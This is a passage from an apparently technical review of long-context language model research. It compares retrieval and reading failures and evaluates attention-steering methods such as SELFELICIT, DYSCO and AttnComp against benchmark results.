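| Correct with the top 200 passages | 76 | 74 | 66 |
| Correct with all relevant articles | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| Correct with all relevant articles, and citing every labelled sentence | 28 | 8 | 28 |

The first and third rows support the title. The models got 14 to 22% of the questions wrong when they were guaranteed the relevant articles, and their error rate rose by 26 to 34 percentage points when they relied on a search for ten passages. Banerjee and colleagues caution that the comparison is uneven because the search had to cover all 609 articles.

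The last row makes the good reading scores harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly but cited all the evidence for only 10%, and did both for 8%. It may have used sentences it did not cite, or answered without them. Some correct answers didn't need every labelled fact. The top ten passages contained every labelled fact for only 28% of these 50 questions, yet the models answered 44 to 60% correctly.

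Their second dataset contains questions about scientific papers, and here search and full reading used the same 11 papers. On the 38 questions that had an answer, five models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the full papers and between 0.51 and 0.57 with the better search method. Each model scored 0.05 to 0.13 lower with search. Even with the full papers, each model was 0.30 to 0.41 short of a perfect score, more than twice what it lost through search. Some of that shortfall may come from strict reference answers, but these results don't support a general claim that reading is not the bottleneck.

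### One hop and two hops

The number of steps in a question affects search and reading differently. A NoLiMa text might mention that Stuart is vegan, and a one-hop question might then ask who cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-hop version asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish.

Search works much worse on the second version because "brandade" is not close to "vegan". In a text of one million characters, it had to return over 202,000 to include the evidence for every two-hop question, which hardly makes the task easier for the model. One-hop questions needed far less text.

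Strong models can combine two facts very accurately when given the text that contains them, even if it is very long. Banerjee and colleagues hid pairs of facts among tens of thousands of unrelated ones. One fact gave the company that launched a product, the other gave the company's city, and the question asked which product came from that city. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length up to one million characters. Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93 and 100% at lengths up to 700,000 characters.

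However, the irrelevant facts looked nothing like the relevant ones. In Diehl and Lim's example, by contrast, every paragraph about the de Bohun family contains plausible names, and Long and colleagues' questions often concern several versions of the same fact. When Qwen3.5 35B had the full history in its prompt, its accuracy on questions about how a fact had changed fell from 49.0% for short histories to 6.7% for long ones. On questions about the current state, it fell from 68.8% to 32.7%.

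### Why the studies disagree

The studies use very different definitions of finding the evidence:

| Study | The evidence counts as found when |
|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Selected heads give the relevant document a large share of their attention |
| Lu and colleagues | A classifier can read its position from the last token's vector |
| *MMLongCite* | It receives high attention while the model answers |
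| Diehl and Lim | The system has opened every labelled paragraph |
| Long and colleagues | A separate search tool can find the conversation that contains it |
| Banerjee and colleagues | The search results include every labelled fact |

The same wrong answer could be a reading failure in one study and a retrieval failure in another. Suppose the expenses rule is in a staff handbook and the model wrongly answers that Ana can claim. Long and colleagues would count the evidence as reachable if a search tool could find the right page, even if the model never saw it. Diehl and Lim would count the page as read if the system opened it, even if no head attended to "except". Zhu and colleagues would credit a head that attended to the exception, even if no later step compared 12 kilometres with 20.

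The task matters just as much. Diehl and Lim used the same system on all three datasets, but the share of wrong answers that came after it had opened all the necessary paragraphs varied widely:

| Dataset | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 92% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 63% | 47% |
| MuSiQue | 37% | 32% |

The main problem seems to be reading on 2WikiMultiHopQA and retrieval on MuSiQue, where a question can require four paragraphs out of 20. A larger collection also makes retrieval more of a problem. In these tests the system chose from 10 or 20 paragraphs. When it had to search 5.23 million Wikipedia introductions for the HotpotQA questions, it opened all the necessary paragraphs for only 42% of the questions with GPT-4.1 Mini and 59% with Haiku 4.5.

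Models also differ when given the same text. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the text contained both a fact about a person and a fact about a dish. GPT-5 cited the first in 95.1% of cases and the second in 98.6%, while GPT-4o cited them in 71.3% and 20.9%. A missing citation for the second fact may be harmless, since a model can know from training that brandade contains fish. To rule out answers from prior knowledge, the researchers replaced the second fact with a false one, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, and asked for the answer that followed from the text. Accuracy fell from 79% with the true facts to 72% for the open model GLM-5.2, and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

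## Does moving attention onto the evidence correct wrong answers?

If a model answered wrongly because it attended to the wrong text, moving its attention to the evidence should correct the answer. If it had already attended to the evidence, this should help much less. Zhu and colleagues corrected most of their model's wrong answers this way, but they needed a label for the relevant document. Other researchers avoid labels by using the model's own attention to pick out the evidence. Their results are harder to interpret, because a method can fail by picking the wrong text. It can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so each result needs a control that makes a similar change with other heads or other text.

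### Marking the evidence in the prompt

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SELFELICIT*, leave the heads alone and change the prompt. They run the model up to the first token of its answer and record how much attention each sentence of the text receives. For a sentence $s$ with $|s|$ tokens, the score is

$$e_s = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{j \in s} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}_j$$

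Here $L$ is the last half of the model's layers and $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, averaged over all heads in layer $\ell$. Every sentence with at least half the top score gets a text marker before and after it. The model then answers again, with an instruction to read the marked sentences carefully.

In the deeper layers, evidence sentences received far more attention per token than other sentences, even when the model's first answer was wrong. In one example, the question was which South Australian city contains the home suburb of the cricketer Walter Giffen. The model first answered "Norwood", which is the suburb. After the method marked the sentence that places Norwood in Adelaide, the model answered "Adelaide".

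As controls, Liu and colleagues marked the whole text, or asked the model to quote the evidence and marked what it quoted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four question-answering datasets:

| Model | No marks | Whole text marked | Quoted sentences marked | Sentences chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 72.6 |
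| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Mistral 12B | 59.7 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.4 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

Marking the sentences chosen by attention beat marking everything by about 1 to 5 points. F1 sometimes rose much more, but partly because the answers were shorter. For Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, F1 rose by 16 points while the share of correct answers rose by only 4.

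Selecting the evidence accurately seems to matter less than we might expect. A separate test on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B compared different layers for choosing which sentences to mark. The first quarter of the layers barely distinguished evidence from other text (an AUC of 59), yet marking the sentences selected this way gave 61.9% correct answers. Using the last half of the layers raised the AUC to 92, but correct answers rose only to 64.9%.

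The researchers also added distracting Wikipedia passages that made the text about 15 times longer. The method typically marked less than 10% of this longer text, but accuracy still fell well below its level without the distractors. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not make full use of the evidence even when it is marked.

### Raising attention while the model writes

A fixed set of marks suits a question whose evidence stays the same throughout the answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, choose the relevant tokens again at every step. Before the model writes a token, they run it only as far as its middle layers and average the attention of its QRHeads, the heads that attend from a question to its evidence. They smooth this average over recent steps and keep the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% or 97.5% of the attention, up to a limit of several thousand tokens.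 They then run the whole model with more attention on the chosen set $S$ in every head:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_j = \frac{b_j \exp(s_j)}{\sum_m b_m \exp(s_m)}, \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } j \in S \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_j$ is the head's ordinary score for token $j$ and $\beta$ is 2 or 2.5. In the invented example where 1,000 irrelevant tokens cut the weight on "except" to 0.05, a $\beta$ of 2 would raise it to 0.095 if "except" were the only chosen token. The change in a single head is therefore modest, but it happens in all of them.

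The researchers developed the method after studying a route-finding task called Path Traversal. The text lists one-way connections between cities, one from each city, and the model has to follow four in a row. As the text grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its QRHeads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5% at most steps, but gave it much less attention in absolute terms. Ye and colleagues conclude that the heads find the evidence but the signal is then diluted. However, a text of that length lists about 2,000 connections, so a connection in the top 5% could still rank below nearly 100 wrong ones.

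They tested how much the choice of heads matters by letting 16 random heads choose the tokens. In another control, they chose the tokens once at the start and kept them for the whole answer. These are the scores for Qwen3 8B:

| How they chose the tokens | Path Traversal, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | InfBench multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
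| QRHeads, at every step | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| Random heads, at every step | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Once, at the start | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

On Path Traversal, most of the gain depended on using the right heads and choosing tokens again at each step, as expected when every step needs a different connection. On LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over realistic long texts, random heads produced almost half of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points amount to at most 11 questions. Sharpening all attention without choosing any tokens can also help. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's HotpotQA score from 46 to 51, compared with 52 for the full method.

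The intervention left many errors uncorrected. Qwen3 8B still failed on two thirds of the routes at 16,000 tokens, and at 32,000 tokens its score rose only from 1 to 2. When the model's reasoning mode was off, the method slightly lowered its LongBench v2 score. Ye and colleagues suspect that better attention helps little on these questions if the model has no chance to reason about what it finds.

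In one case, the model had already found the right passage in a long conversation but copied its dialogue in the wrong order and repeated a block of it. The intervention removed the repetition but did not correct the order.

### Training through the retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use the heads to train the model instead of steering attention for each answer. They select heads with Wu and colleagues' copy-paste score, 40 in Llama 3.1 8B and 79 in Qwen3 8B. The model then answers ordinary chat prompts twice, once normally and once with these heads disabled. Direct preference optimization, a standard training method, makes the normal answers more likely relative to the impaired ones. The prompts average only 64 tokens, so the model gets no practice with long texts.

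The controls replace the impaired answers with answers from other sources. The table shows scores on the HELMET collection at 128,000 tokens:

| Source of the rejected answers | Llama: average | Llama: citing sources | Llama: ranking passages | Llama: summaries | Qwen3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 | 44.73 |
| Retrieval heads disabled | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 | 45.62 |
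| As many non-retrieval heads disabled | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 | 45.48 |
| As many random heads disabled | 47.04 | 3.88 | 10.79 | 34.10 | 45.86 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 33.12 | 45.51 |

In Llama, training against a smaller model's answers produced half of the average gain without using any knowledge of the heads. The additional benefit from disabling retrieval heads is clearest in citing sources and ranking passages, which both require the model to go back to particular parts of the text. The citation score is still very poor, at 5.25 out of 100. Summaries improved slightly more when the researchers disabled other heads instead.

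Using random heads in training gave Qwen3 marginally better scores at 128,000 tokens than using retrieval heads, but it lowered the model's scores at all four shorter lengths. Ma and Okazaki attribute Qwen3's smaller gains to retrieval being spread over more of its heads. If other heads can partly replace the disabled ones, the impaired answers differ less from the normal ones, and the model has less to learn from.

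The training strengthened the intended heads. In Llama, the copy-paste scores of the 40 selected heads rose by 0.051 on average, while those of the other heads rose by 0.001. But this kind of training can change weights anywhere in the model. To attribute the better answers to these heads, researchers would have to restore the heads' old weights and check whether the improvement disappeared.

### Removing the text that heads pass over

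If irrelevant text draws attention away from the evidence, deleting that text should help as much as steering attention. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) tests this with Llama 3.1 8B and 100 retrieved documents per question. It measures attention from the question to each document, using 16 heads placed after the model's first 13 layers. It keeps documents in descending order of attention until they and the opening instruction together account for 95% of the total. The model then answers from the documents that remain.

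This made the text 17 times shorter on average. Accuracy over five datasets was 42.3%, the same as with all 100 documents, compared with 24.3% with none. The model evidently didn't need the text that the heads had not selected, but removing that text did not improve its accuracy.

Accuracy rose to 44.2% after Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the attention layer used for selection. The gain averaged 3.3 points on the three multi-hop datasets, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points on Natural Questions, which has simpler questions. These small gains suggest that distraction by irrelevant documents caused only a minority of the errors. The share could be larger than the gains suggest, because the search may have missed some of the evidence and the filter may have deleted more.

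Before fine-tuning, accuracy depended heavily on the layer at which documents were selected. Selecting them after 15 layers gave an accuracy of 40.9%, but selecting them after 7 layers gave 12.4%, which was worse than using no documents. After 23 layers, the method discarded nearly everything and accuracy was 26.2%. With fine-tuning, accuracy was between 41.8% and 43.7% at all three depths. Training can apparently make heads at many depths into useful filters, whether or not the model normally relies on them to find evidence.

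Tan and colleagues found that this kind of filtering can also do harm. They used attention to choose which search results an agent built on DeepDiver-7B keeps. With their own set of attention heads and scoring rule, the agent's success rate rose on all four benchmarks, from 13.8% to 17.2% on the hardest and from 79.6% to 82.2% on the easiest, but it fell on all four with QRHeads.

### The weakest link in two-document questions

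Multi-hop questions are a harder test of steering because a model can fail either to find the evidence or to combine it. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, ask which step fails. For each question, they gave five models 18 documents, two of which held the necessary facts. For example, to name the county where the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born, a model needs one document that links Dane to Eldon, Missouri, and another that places Eldon in Miller County. They used 1,246 such questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, which is about invented news events that the models could not have learned in training.

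They divided the 18 documents into beginning, middle and end blocks of six each. Accuracy depended much more on which block held the two relevant documents than on the distance between them. Moving them further apart within a block typically changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, but Ministral 8B lost 14.7 points on MuSiQue when both moved from the beginning block to the end block. Position had a smaller effect on NeoQA.

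The researchers then put the two documents in different blocks. Accuracy fell to roughly the level that the model reached with both documents in the worse block, which Zhang and colleagues call the "Weakest Link Law". Suppose a model finds a document at the beginning with probability 0.9 and one in the middle with probability 0.6, and always answers correctly if it finds both. If the two searches are independent, the chances of a correct answer are:

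| Position of the two documents | Independent searches | Weakest-link pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the beginning | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One at the beginning, one in the middle | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Both in the middle | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the weakest-link pattern, a well-placed first document does not compensate at all for a badly placed second one. This could happen if the same difficult questions fail whenever any of their evidence is in a weak position. "Law" is a strong word for a pattern found in five models of up to 14 billion parameters, with one number of documents and one way of dividing them.

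### Telling the model which documents to use

To find out whether the models were overlooking documents or failing to combine them, Zhang and colleagues added "The answer is in Document X and Document Y" to the prompt and told the model to use these documents as its main reference. They describe this as steering attention, but they change only the prompt and do not intervene on any head.

With the correct document numbers, accuracy on MuSiQue rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were in the end block, and the differences between blocks shrank. Gains on NeoQA were smaller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is recognising the evidence, and that models can combine the facts once they find them.

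The attention measurements give some support to the idea that moving attention onto the evidence corrects wrong answers. In 20 examples where the instruction had corrected Qwen2.5 7B's answer, the relevant documents received a larger share of the attention, mostly in deep layers and across many heads. But attention might have risen just as much in cases where the answer stayed wrong, which these examples didn't include. In the MuSiQue prompts, the instruction also came before the documents, so it could have changed how the model processed them as well as where it attended when it answered.

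A further test puts an upper limit on what better attention could achieve. Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when given only the two relevant documents, compared with about 23.3% when given all 18. Almost 60% of its answers were therefore still wrong with every distraction removed. The other models scored between 20% and 45% with only the relevant documents. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably acceptable, since the scoring required an exact match. Even so, failure to recognize the evidence seems to explain most of the loss from badly placed evidence, but not most of the errors.

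When the instruction named the wrong documents, accuracy fell on MuSiQue and the answers became about twice as long. On NeoQA, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a language model wrote NeoQA's texts in patterns that other models follow easily. A simpler possible explanation is that the added instruction could reduce wrong refusals even when the document numbers are wrong, because both prompts allow the model to reply that the documents don't contain the answer, and the instruction states that they do. This might also be why instructions with one correct and one incorrect number still did better than no instruction. A control instruction stating only that the answer was somewhere in the documents would separate this effect from the effect of the document numbers.

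Qwen3 8B was much less affected by misleading instructions in its reasoning mode, where it wrote about five times as many tokens. The paper reports that even with 16 distractors present, it matched or exceeded its score with only the two relevant documents. The appendix reports some loss on MuSiQue, so the result is clearer for NeoQA. Extended reasoning gives a model more chances to return to a document it missed at first. It helped less with combining the facts. With only the relevant documents, the MuSiQue score was 44.7% with reasoning and 42.5% without.

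### Errors that steering repairs and errors that it leaves

Steering works best when the evidence states the answer and something else competes with that answer. *CounterFact* tests whether a model follows a statement in the prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B scores 99.0 on this test with its steering method when the relevant text is marked in advance. A question that depends on a chain of facts can also become easy once the model has every fact in the chain, as in the variable puzzle from *HeadMem*.

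Steering attention helps much less when it is already on the evidence. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examines a task where the model has to recognise that a letter matches an earlier one. When models missed a match, their attention was on the right letter. But in 41 to 57% of these cases, a classifier trained on correct trials found that the heads' outputs already indicated the wrong answer. Increasing attention to the same letter would probably strengthen these wrong outputs.

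The right information can even reach the model's final layer without determining the answer. In a test with competing variables, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier could identify the correct value from that layer in 73.9% of the cases that the model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance. As with Lu and colleagues' classifier, the model itself may be unable to use the information that the classifier detects.

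Changing the heads' outputs instead of their attention did not reliably improve answers in one study. *ChainSearch* (2026) tried pushing the outputs of selected heads in directions associated with correct reasoning. On 256 test problems, one version improved 5 outcomes and worsened 4, and another improved 3 and worsened 7. Pushing the selected heads' outputs did not help more consistently than pushing those of random heads.

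For Ana's question, more attention to "except" could help if the model had overlooked the exception, but it would help less if the model had misjudged whether 12 is below 20. A method that selected "may claim" as the evidence could make the wrong answer more likely.

### Why a successful repair does not identify the cause

Suppose one head reads the exception and pushes the logit difference by 2 towards "No", while a shortcut head reads "may claim" and pushes it by 3 towards "Yes". The model answers "Yes". If we double the first head's contribution by raising its attention to the exception, the model answers "No" by a margin of 1. This corrects the answer even though the first head was already working correctly and the shortcut head caused the error. Halving the shortcut head's contribution would also correct the answer, with "No" ahead by 0.5.

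The improvements from methods that rely on the model's own attention have even more possible explanations. *DYSCO* uses the QRHeads to choose tokens but increases attention to those tokens in every head, so any head could produce the improvement. *SELFELICIT* adds marks and an instruction to the prompt, which can affect the whole computation.

To show that particular heads caused an error, researchers would need to find that these heads attend less to the evidence when the model is wrong, that lowering their attention on questions the model gets right produces similar errors, and that restoring attention in those heads alone removes the errors. Zhu and colleagues come closest, because they compared attention for right and wrong answers and then both raised and lowered it. Even in their experiment, the added attention may have corrected some answers by compensating for a fault elsewhere in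 the model.
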